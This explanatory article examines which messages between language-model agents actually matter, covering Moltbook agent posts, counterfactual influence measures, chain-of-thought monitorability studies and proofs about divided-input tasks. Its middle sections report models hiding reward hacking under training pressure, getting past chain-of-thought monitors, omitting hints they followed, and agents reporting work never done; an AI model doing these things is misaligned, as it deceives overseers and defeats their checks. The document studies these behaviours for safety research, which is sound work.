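# Load-bearing and decorative messages between language-model agents

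## What makes a message load-bearing or decorative

Large language models increasingly run as agents, which work through tasks step by step, use tools such as web browsers and code editors, and exchange messages with other agents. Some of those messages carry results that the receiving agent could not have produced or found alone. Others make no difference to how well the receiving agent does. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a large public collection of messages that hardly any agent seems to have needed.

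Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, where agents post in topic communities, comment and vote while people watch. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site launched on 28 January, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought it. Most of the activity comes from a timer, which Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Form Without Function*. A person installs Moltbook as an add-on to an agent framework called OpenClaw, and every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops. No shared task depends on these posts and comments. People also seem to have prompted much of the posting directly, as CNBC reported at the time.

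In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) gathered about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the site's first three weeks and examined whether the comments had anything to do with their posts. For roughly 50,000 pairs of comment and post, they dropped common words such as "the" and divided the number of words the two texts shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They then subtracted the average overlap between the same comment and ten randomly chosen posts. A score of zero means that the comment overlaps with its own post no more than it does, on average, with the random ones. By this measure, 65% of comments had no vocabulary that tied them to their own post, and 56% shared no content word with it. A comment can discuss a post in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the comparison with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a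 list of numbers. Only 29% of the comments with no shared word were noticeably related to their post in meaning.

Only 5% of comments replied to another comment. The rest were posted directly under the original post, and they increasingly repeated each other. In 20,000 posts with at least five comments, Shekkizhar and Earle measured the fraction of each comment's words that had not appeared in earlier comments. It fell from 82% for the second comment to 32% for the fifteenth and about 10% for the thirtieth. Some of that decline would happen in any long thread, because earlier comments use up the common words, so the last figure would be more informative alongside one for human threads of the same length. A language model that sorted 2,000 of the comments labelled 28% as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive. These percentages may not hold for the whole site, because Shekkizhar and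 Earle fixed in advance how many comments with high, zero and negative overlap to include in the sample.

Other counts show a similar pattern. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments got no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads, so comments there had little chance of reaching the author, whatever their content. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity on Moltbook follows many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, such as a few very active members and attention that fades with time. But these regularities concern how much agents post and when, and Holtz notes that such patterns also appear in many networks where nobody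 is conversing.

None of these researchers could rerun an agent with a message removed. Overlap between a comment and its post is a hint that the post affected the commenter, and novelty is a hint that a comment gave later readers something they lacked. Both are properties of the text, but whether a message matters depends on the agent that reads it and what that agent already has.

### How a message reaches another agent

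Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model receives a stretch of text, called its context, and continues it. The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model's only other information is what its parameters retain from training. A message can therefore affect an agent only by entering its context.

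Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a typical case. Its documentation, *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, explains that the sender calls a tool with a name and some text, which the receiver reads between two of its own tool calls. The text arrives with the sender's name and usually a reply address, but without the sender's conversation history or files. In the documentation's two-line sample message, the sender reports that a change to a database's structure is finished, that the new column is tenant_id, and that the other agent can now safely update its work from the main branch of the code.

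An agent can also start a helper, called a subagent. According to Anthropic, a subagent ordinarily begins with a fresh context and a written description of its task, without the conversation that led to the task, and returns only its final report. It may process tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Something similar happens at a handoff, when another agent, or a later session of the same agent, takes over work using a written record.

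The sender has usually reasoned in private before it writes a message. Current models write out a chain of thought before their answer, which the programmer Armin Ronacher describes as ordinary text in a scratchpad. The sender normally doesn't pass this text on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* notes that developers who use the company's models through its programming interface cannot see these tokens, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* adds that users get them only in summarised form. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for connecting agents, makes it a design principle that agents can cooperate without having to share their thoughts or plans.

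So the receiver works from a second text, which the sender wrote after its reasoning and separately from it. A message about work the sender has already finished is an after-the-fact account, because writing it was not part of doing the work. The work would have gone the same way if the sender had described it differently, so the message's faithfulness (how accurately it reports the reasoning or actions it describes) is an open question.

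### What the receiver needs

A message is load-bearing for a receiver if, given the information and computation available to it, the receiver would do its task worse without the message's content. A message, or part of one, is decorative if someone could remove or replace its content without making the receiver do worse. The same message can be load-bearing for one receiver and decorative for another. The line about tenant_id is load-bearing for an agent that must write queries against the new database and whose copy of the code predates the change, but it is decorative for an agent correcting the spelling on a help page.

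A receiver can need a message in two ways. It has an information need when it lacks facts that the sender has, such as a column name. It has a computation need when it has the facts but cannot, within its budget, carry out the steps that the sender carried out. For example, two agents may have the same faulty program, but only one has spent an hour tracing the fault to a single line. A larger budget or a stronger model can remove a computation need, but it helps with an information need only if the receiver can also look up the missing facts.

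Much of the subject's interest comes from the idea that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot solve the task without it. A model writing a chain of thought already has the question and all its facts, so it needs its own text only for computation. Agents can also need each other's messages for information, and a result about chains of thought does not automatically carry over to that case.

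It is easy to confuse whether a message was needed with whether it influenced the receiver, whether it was true, and whether the receiver could check it. A message influences the receiver if it changes the receiver's behaviour, for better or worse. If an agent already has the right column name but reads a wrong one in a message and switches to it, the message influenced the agent but wasn't needed. An agent may also need the information in a message but fail to use it. If it skips over the line about tenant_id and writes queries that fail, the message was decorative in that run, even though it contained the crucial fact, because the queries would have failed without it too.

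A message can be load-bearing whether or not it is true. If the sender gets the name wrong, a receiver that depends on the message will probably get it wrong too, unless it can query the database itself. An agent that lacks a fact often lacks the means to verify it, so it must trust the messages it needs most. When an agent needs the result of a computation, it can often check the result more easily, because some results are hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, tracing a fault may take an hour, while running a test on the repaired line takes seconds.

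A paragraph that is decorative for the receiving agent may still be informative for a person who oversees the agents. Monitorability is the degree to which such an observer can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour from a text, for example whether the agent will skip a test.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers faced a version of this problem before language models dominated the field, when they trained small neural networks to play games with a communication channel and wanted to know whether the networks had learned to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently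 than a blank message would. Most of the measures then in use tested only signalling.

Lowe and colleagues had two networks play one-round games in which both could see the full table of payoffs. Each network sent the other a symbol, and then both acted at once. When the payoffs changed every round, the symbols began to track the sender's next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between a player's symbol and its own action, which is zero when the two are unrelated. In the smallest games it was about 0.20. They then trained the players again, but replaced each symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. The symbols could no longer help either player, but speaker consistency was still about 0.20.

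The symbol was correlated with the action because each network computed both from the same internal layers, which had already sorted the situations by which action to take. The correlation would appear whether or not it served any purpose. With separate networks for acting and signalling, the figure fell to 0.03. The players also had little reason to listen, because there was no information need in the sense used above. A classifier could predict a player's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the symbol together. Changing the symbol made almost no difference to the other player's action in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the largest.

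Lowe and colleagues did not argue that this failure is common, and they studied small networks that start from random settings, which are very different from today's agents. But the same failure is possible in today's agents. A progress report can describe its sender's work accurately and still have no effect on what its receiver does. Someone who reads only the message log can see the signalling but has to guess whether it changed the receiver's behavior.

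To measure listening one has to change the message and watch the receiver. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a number. Take the receiver's situation *s* at one moment and the message *m* that it actually got, and write down the probability of each action *a* that it might take next. Then work out the same probabilities for other messages that the sender might have sent, and average them, giving likelier messages more weight. The result is the receiver's behaviour with the message left out of account. The influence of the message is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

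influence = D( p(*a* | *m*, *s*) ‖ p(*a* | *s*) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the message does not change the receiver's choices. The measure is counterfactual because it compares what the receiver does with what it would have done if only the message had been different.

Jaques and colleagues used this quantity as a reward, so that agents learned to send messages that changed what others did. Influence was rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, mostly when the sender had something relevant to pass on. Agents that were influenced more also tended to get more reward from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Receivers learned only from their own game rewards and could ignore messages that did not increase them, so influence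 was a fair sign that a message was useful. Jaques and colleagues warned that this may not hold in one-off encounters, where a sender faces no penalty for being unreliable. It is also doubtful for language-model agents, which have had no such training with a particular partner and may act on a passage just because it is in their context.

Judging whether the change was an improvement requires the receiver's results on a task, which the formula does not include. The most obvious experiment is message removal, which runs the receiver without the message and keeps all else equal. Lowe and colleagues caution that neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so a missing message may hurt performance even if the messages contained nothing useful. The usual remedy is message replacement, which gives the receiver a similar message from another question or one it wrote itself. *Do Latent Channels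 Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies these tests to language-model agents that exchange latent messages, which pass a model's internal numbers instead of text.

### An invented example

Suppose a receiver answers a set of difficult questions. For each question, a sender has written a message with a page of explanation followed by an answer.

| What the receiver gets | Questions right |
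|---|---|
| No message | 40% |
| A message about another question | 41% |
| The answer alone | 78% |
| The full message | 80% |

The receiver scores 40 percentage points higher with the full message than with no message, so something in the message is load-bearing for this receiver. We can't tell from this comparison what it is. Any page of careful-looking text might have prompted the receiver to work harder, or the blank might have hurt its performance. The message about another question tests both possibilities because it looks the same and fills the same gap. It raises the score by one point. Unless it also distracts the receiver about as much as it helps, the other 39 points come from content about the question at hand.

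Most of that content is the answer, which alone brings the receiver to 78%. The explanation adds two percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 questions in each condition. On this evidence, the page of reasoning is decorative, or close to it, and the answer on the last line is load-bearing.

The figures do not show whether the receiver needed information or computation. One test would be to give it more time but no message. If its accuracy rose from 40% towards 80%, it had been short of computation. An average gain of 40 points could also include losses, if the receiver got 45 more questions right in every hundred but got five wrong that it would have answered correctly alone. And if the sender is right 80% of the time, a receiver that copies every answer will also score 80%, without checking anything. Planting wrong answers and counting how many the receiver rejects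 would show whether it checks.

The figures also don't include a run in which the answer is right and the explanation above it is false. Falsifying an explanation is a bigger change than leaving it out, because a bad argument might lead the receiver to reject a correct answer. If accuracy stayed near 80% even with a false explanation, the results would give no sign that the explanation was wrong.

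## Chain of thought on questions too hard to answer without it

A language model produces each token in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass, which performs a fixed amount of computation. When a problem takes more consecutive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. If the steps do fit, the model can work out its answer before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning may not show how it reached that answer.

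*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles that a chain of thought can play. As rationalization, it justifies an answer the model has already reached internally, so nothing forces the true reason into the text. As computation, it carries steps that the model cannot do in one pass. Those steps have to be written down, where a monitor (a person or another model that reads the text) can find them. The paper argues that if the most dangerous things a model could do are also hard, such as planning a long sabotage, monitors are more likely to catch them than earlier experiments had suggested.

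In those experiments, researchers slipped hints into test questions, as Anthropic did in an influential study published in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic also found that faithfulness was lower, on average, on harder questions. A hard question does not make a hint hard to follow, so this finding only appears to contradict the necessity argument. A model given a difficult chemistry problem and a note that the answer is C can copy the C without calculating anything. Emmons and colleagues therefore made the hint itself difficult.

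### The hint experiment

The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science problems, and the models were all from Google's Gemini family. Each model saw the questions in three conditions. The first had no hint, to measure how often the model picks a given wrong option anyway. In the second, metadata around the question named a wrong option as the answer, so the model could follow the hint by copying a letter. In the third, the model had to calculate the hinted answer from a rule. A typical rule numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder after division by 4 is 2, which stands for C, again a wrong option.

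Emmons and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not reliably work out such a rule without writing out the calculation. The models followed the simple hints at well above the baseline rate and often did not mention them. They followed the complex hints at close to the baseline rate, and when they did follow one, they often wrote out the calculation. Emmons and colleagues also pressured the models to hide their reasoning from a monitor, which the models struggled to do on tasks that required them to reason in writing.

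The original study covered one model family, and its code and data are not public. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the hint experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the original study, they gave each model only questions that it could already answer, 60 per model, because a model that does not know the answer may follow any hint. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved the rate at which the model followed complex hints and barely changed the rate for simple ones. Some of the complex-hint following in the original study therefore probably came from questions that the models could not answer by themselves.

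For each model, Dhoot and colleagues measured how often it chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to about zero for most models. It was still 5 points for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, and 17 for Qwen3.5-122B, though Qwen3.5-122B received a different type of complex hint, so its figure is not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always showed the calculation.

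The central result therefore holds well beyond Gemini, but its meaning is less clear. A model may fail to follow a complex hint because it cannot decode it without writing out the steps, which is the assumption behind the necessity argument, or because it is less inclined to act on a suspicious hint once it has to spell out what it is doing. Dhoot and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The low rate of following complex hints also leaves few cases in which to measure honesty. Almost every model that followed complex hints concealed them less often than simple ones, but the margins of error are wide. The evidence that necessity makes hidden influence rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model disclose the hints it does follow.

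Dhoot and colleagues also measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint when it could reason in writing minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. Besides letter arithmetic, they tested four other kinds of hint, each at three levels of difficulty. Nearly every model could decode nearly everything with written reasoning, so the differences in necessity came from what each model could do without it. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from it and GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56. Most models solved elimination puzzles at once, while gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning. None of these tasks required written reasoning from every model, and tasks that require it from today's models may not require it from stronger ones.

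In the same measurements, the rate at which models followed hints without mentioning them stayed at or below 30% for every combination of model and hint type, including those where writing made no difference to accuracy. The necessity argument does not explain this. If models reported hints only when they had to, unmentioned following should have been common wherever a model could decode the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made reasoning in writing a habit. Such a habit is less secure than a necessity because further training could remove it without any loss of ability.

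### Necessary for what?

In the hint experiment, the monitor looks for use of the hint, which is also the step that requires computation. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that what a monitor looks for is often not what requires the computation. A model may need to write out reasoning to reach its answer, but not to do the thing the monitor is checking for. They replace the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels, and a case at one level also meets the conditions of the levels below it. They illustrate the levels with a model that diagnoses patients while a monitor tries to tell from its reasoning whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

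| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for | The medical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is so easy that the model can diagnose it at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for | Age slightly biases the necessary steps, and the model cannot apply its influence separately |
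| 3.m | At least *m* passes in a row devoted mainly to that property | The model must reason about the patient's age for a long stretch |

If rationalization were the only source of omissions, omissions would occur only in cases no higher than Level 0. To test this, Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that a model gets right only when it reasons, and facts whose influence they could measure. One of their datasets describes thyroid patients by 22 attributes, such as age, sex, medication and hormone levels, and the model must choose among ten conditions. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

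To measure the influence of an attribute, they deleted the sentence that contained it and had the model reason through the case again, many times over. Call *p*₁₁ the rate of correct diagnoses when the attribute is present and the model reasons, and *p*₀₁ the rate when the attribute is missing and the model reasons. The excess fraction, a quantity borrowed from epidemiology, is then

R = max(0, *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

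In an invented example, the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it is not. Out of every hundred attempts with the attribute, 50 are correct, and the model could have gotten about 40 of those right without it. At least 10 of the 50 therefore depend on the patient's sex, so R is 20%. The true share may be larger. For example, a model might use a laboratory value in every case where it has one, yet get half of those cases right from other evidence when the value is missing. R would then be 50%, even though the model used the value every time.

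The next step is to see how often the written reasoning reflects the influence. A second language model read the chains of thought behind the correct answers and marked an attribute as articulated only if the reasoning actively used it. Merely repeating the patient's details at the start did not count. The monitorability score compares this articulation rate with R:

score = min(1, articulation rate / R)

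In the invented example, if 1% of the correct answers came with reasoning that used the patient's sex, the score would be 1/20, or 0.05. A score below 1 means the reasoning mentions the attribute less often than the attribute must have mattered. A score of 1 is weaker evidence, because a model that called every attribute important would always score 1.

To rule out rationalization, Bürger and colleagues also made the model answer without reasoning, with the attribute present. They counted reasoning as necessary only if the model then gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 0.01. A model that almost never gives an answer without reasoning is very unlikely to have chosen that answer before it began to reason. They also required the attribute to raise the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points, to keep noise and trivial effects out of the score.

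In the thyroid cases that met both conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average. The attribute "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone given as medication, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. These percentages do not apply to thyroid diagnoses in general, because they cover only cases in which the attribute was known to matter. The reasoning also left sex and age largely unmentioned in a second medical dataset with 48 possible diseases. Bürger and colleagues report failures in four models from two families, the largest with 31 billion parameters.

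These omissions could arise if the model works through the laboratory values in writing and adds the patient's sex only at the last moment, in a single pass, as at Level 1. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the attribute into the question, kept the reasoning and the model's internal record of it frozen, and made the model answer. The attribute had only 7% of its usual effect in the case of sex, and 14% in the case of the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning while the model was writing it, even though a reader could not see it there. This puts the failures at Level 2.

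How that happens is unknown. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an attribute may tilt many steps slightly, or that the model may reason about it internally without writing it down. The model may also use the attribute implicitly. Normal hormone levels can differ between men and women, so a model may call a value high because the patient is a man without giving that reason. In that case, the written reasoning is not obviously false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint experiments on similar grounds, since a chain of thought can omit an influence without misdescribing the steps it does contain. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, takes a related view. It treats the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as an account of the model's thinking. The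 model uses the scratchpad to keep track of results, but it does not need to write down the patient's sex, because it can look that up in the question at any step.

Bürger and colleagues refute the general claim that a chain of thought becomes monitorable once the model needs it for its answer, but they do not refute the hint experiment. Following a complex hint takes several steps devoted to the hint, and they think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues were testing at Level 3.m. They expect reasoning to become monitorable at that level if *m* is large enough, provided that training has not pushed the model to hide things, the model has little control over its reasoning, and the reasoning is legible. They have not tested this. They also had to assume that an attribute with a sizeable effect is one of the key factors that good reasoning should mention, although it might only change close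 decisions. Still, the distinction between the levels can explain both results, because a monitor will probably see a long calculation but miss a fact that the model can use without calculating.

### What training does to the text

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The analysis focused on reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

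In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model talked about hacking at a roughly constant rate, so pressure on the text probably caused the change. This is one small run, and even at its end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But anyone who had counted only the mentions would have concluded that the training was working. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google says it avoids training directly against its chain-of-thought monitors. He also reports that Argon can often get past such monitors when it has a motive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. One would expect this drop in performance if the model needs its text on hard tasks and not on easy ones.

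Training that rewards only the final result seems to do less damage. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good outcomes. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. These two runs don't rule out a decline in much larger ones.

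That study is also the broadest attempt so far to measure monitorability, with 13 evaluations of three types. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the outcome, such as cheating on a programming task. In almost every setting, monitors did considerably better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. At a given level of ability, a small model that reasons at length tends to be easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the small model a monitorability tax. This pattern fits the necessity argument,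 because a larger model can do more in each pass and so depends less on written reasoning.

By late 2026 there was some evidence that showing a monitor an agent's chain of thought can make it miss more violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when given only the log of actions, and 51% when the full chain of thought was added. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the decline or give the number of cases, so the result may not extend far. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Another possibility is that the reasoning gave the monitor a plausible excuse for actions it would otherwise have questioned. An agent reading another agent's message is in a similar position to the monitor, and more text may make either of them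 less alert.

Even a monitor's success does not show that the reasoning is faithful, because a text can show that a hint mattered without describing how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested 398 questions with hints. One hint, that an expert endorsed a wrong option, changed the model's answer on 112 questions, and a monitor detected the change easily. But the researchers intervened at various places inside the model and found none that selectively controlled the effect.

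### From a chain of thought to a message

Suppose the most favourable reading of this research is right, and long calculations leave a trustworthy trace when a model has to write them out. Whether messages between agents can be trusted in the same way depends on three premises behind that result: the model cannot do the task without writing, the steps reach the answer through the text, and the same model writes and reads the text. Together, these premises explain why the trace should be accurate. A model that skips a necessary step, or writes a false one, has no correct step to read back and is likely to get its own answer wrong.

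The premise that the model cannot do the task without writing fails for a sender that has already reasoned in private, because it writes its message after the reasoning is done. An agent that has traced a fault to a single line can name the right line and still give a false account of how it found it, and agents do sometimes report work they never did. The receiving agent may badly need the message, but that need did not shape the sender's reasoning. The premise holds only when the sender reasons in the message itself, for example when an agent without a private scratchpad solves a problem step by step in a shared channel.

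*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) provides direct evidence of what models include in their private reasoning but leave out of their visible answers. Young gave questions with misleading hints to 12 reasoning models whose private reasoning can be inspected, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched the private reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

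| Where the hint words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, someone who saw only the answer would have missed an influence that was visible in the private text. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints, and none of those answers contained a hint word. Models acknowledged hints from a professor fairly often, but were much less likely to acknowledge hints based on an answer they had supposedly given before or on information they should not have had.

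Young's word search is crude and may overstate the gap. Some of the words, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for other reasons, and private reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, so it has far more room for accidental matches than a short answer. An answer to a user also differs somewhat from a message to another agent, which might get more detail if it asked. But OpenAI saw something similar when it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors learned more from the new reasoning the question prompted than from the reply.

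Models also have more control over their public text than over their chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about how to write, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models followed the instructions less than 10% of the time in their chain of thought, but between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time in their final output. A sender with a reason to omit a fact would therefore be able to do so much more easily in a message than in its reasoning.

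**Even in a single model, the text is only part of the path by which the steps reach the answer.** *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a flow of information from the question through the chain of thought to the answer. But the question stays in the model's context, so information can also go straight from question to answer. The chain of thought can therefore be necessary and still omit something in the question that matters. Later passes can also use the internal values that the model computed while writing, which is why Bürger and colleagues had to freeze those values as well as the words.

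A text message closes both of these side routes, because the receiver gets only the words, unless the two agents share files or exchange latent messages. A person who reads the message therefore knows what the sender passed on with more certainty than a chain of thought can offer. But the message doesn't show how the sender reached its result, because the sender worked through those steps in a different text. The premise therefore holds only for what the receiver learned, and an overseer who wants to know why an agent chose a line of code to delete also needs to know how the sender reached its result.

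**In a chain of thought, the same model writes the text and reads it.** A model working alone gains nothing from deceiving itself, and training acts on its writing and reading together. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a search for the chains of thought that best help the model reach a highly rewarded answer. Messages between agents are shaped this way only if developers train the sender and receiver together and reward them for their joint results. Otherwise the sender has mostly learned to write outputs that users and graders approve of, and a report can win approval by sounding thorough. Running both agents on the same underlying model makes little difference, because a receiver without the sender's private reasoning can't notice that a step is missing.

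One advantage of a separate reader is that it should favour plain language, because a message has to make sense to an agent that was not there when the sender did the work. A model could in principle do its working in a shorthand that only it can use. Dhoot and colleagues caution that they tested whether models wrote out their calculations openly, so their results don't cover disguised ones. The advantage is smaller between copies of one model, which might understand the same shorthand.

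A sender that has already reasoned in private no longer needs to write out its steps, so we lose that reason to expect an accurate account of them. The receiver's needs might still make parts of the message accurate. If the receiver fails without a certain fact, and the sender has been trained or instructed to make the joint task succeed, the message has to include that fact and get it right. This would apply only to content that the receiver uses and can't get any other way. For most tasks it is hard to be sure that the receiver has no other source, but for some one can prove that the agents have to communicate.

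## Tasks whose input is divided among agents

If an answer depends on a part of the input that an agent hasn't seen, the agent must get that part, or something computed from it, from elsewhere. Such tasks are the clearest cases of an information need, and for some of them researchers have proved how many messages the agents must exchange. Messier versions occur in practice, such as when two coding agents receive separate requirements, or when an agent carries out a plan after seeing only part of the context.

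The proofs come from *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025). In its setup, *w* agents divide an input of *N* symbols equally, and each agent sees only its own stretch of *N*/*w* symbols. Many systems for long documents work similarly, with each worker reading one chunk and a manager combining the workers' reports.

### How many messages a task needs

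Rizvi-Martel and colleagues represent each run of such a system as a graph. Each node is one agent at one moment. An arrow from a node to the same agent's next node is a token of that agent's chain of thought, and an arrow to another agent's node is a message, also a single token. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

The graph gives three measures of the resources used. Its size is the number of nodes, which represents the total computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path, which roughly corresponds to the time until the answer arrives. The communication budget is the number of nodes that send a message, and a message to all agents counts as one. The agents are simplified transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

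For any task, a single agent can simulate all the others by taking their turns one after another, so dividing the task never reduces the total computation by more than a constant factor. Dividing it can reduce the waiting time, but only if the number of messages grows with the number of agents. If a fixed number of messages is enough however many agents share the input, a single agent could already solve the task in a fixed number of steps, so dividing it would save no time.

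Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then work out the costs of three tasks, leaving out constant factors:

| Task | Messages | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one item in a list | Constant | Constant | *w* |
| State tracking: combine a sequence of operations | *w* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *N* |
| *k*-hop reasoning: follow a chain of *k* facts | *k* | *k* | *w* × *k* |

In recall, the input is a list of pairs, such as names and telephone numbers, and every agent knows which name to look for. Each agent is a transformer and can search its part of the list in one step. Only one agent finds the name, and it sends the number to the manager. The number of messages is constant only if the other agents send nothing. In the detailed proof, however, they each return a token meaning "not found", which would count as a message under the paper's own definition.

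State tracking means applying a sequence of operations and reporting the result, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. Each agent first combines the operations in its own part. Neighbouring agents then combine their results in pairs, the pairs combine theirs, and so on, which takes about log *w* rounds. The number of messages has to grow with *w* because, in the cases the proof covers, every part can change the result, and an agent that sent nothing would leave its part out.

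A question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" needs two hops, because the agents have to find George's friend before they can tell which fact about a boss matters. The manager therefore sends out the first lookup and waits for a reply before sending the next. In the worst case, the relevant facts alternate between two agents, and a known result in communication complexity shows that any method then needs at least about *k* messages for *k* hops. Adding agents lets the system hold more facts but doesn't let it follow the chain any faster.

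### The parity of eight bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it has an even number. It is a simple case of state tracking. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues illustrate it with the string 11100100, which four agents can divide like this:

| Agent | Its part | Its message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1 |
| 4 | 00 | 0 |

A manager that adds the four messages gets 2, which is even, so the parity is 0. This is correct because the string has four 1s. In the original illustration, the fourth agent is also the manager and the agents combine their results in pairs, so they send only three messages.

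If exactly one agent sends the wrong bit, the answer is wrong. If one bit is missing, the manager can only guess, and with random strings it will be right half the time. Every message is therefore load-bearing. But suppose the second agent adds that it has eleven bits, checked them twice and counted seven 1s. All of this is false, since it has two bits and one of them is a 1. The manager still gets the right answer if it reads only the bit at the end. A language model acting as the manager might react to a strange explanation, but the task doesn't require it to read one.

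So the part of a message that the receiver needs can be as small as a single bit. Needing that bit doesn't make it correct, and gives the receiver no reason to trust the text around it. The manager has never seen the second agent's part of the input, and the other three messages contain no information about it, so a 0 would look as plausible as a 1. A model reading its own chain of thought is better placed, because it still has the question in its context and can redo a step.

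Even a correct final answer does not show that the messages were true. Two wrong bits cancel out, so the answer is wrong only if the number of errors is odd. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate how errors add up when agents combine *N* bits in pairs. If each step independently gives the wrong bit with probability ε, then

P(wrong answer) = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*N* − 1)) / 2

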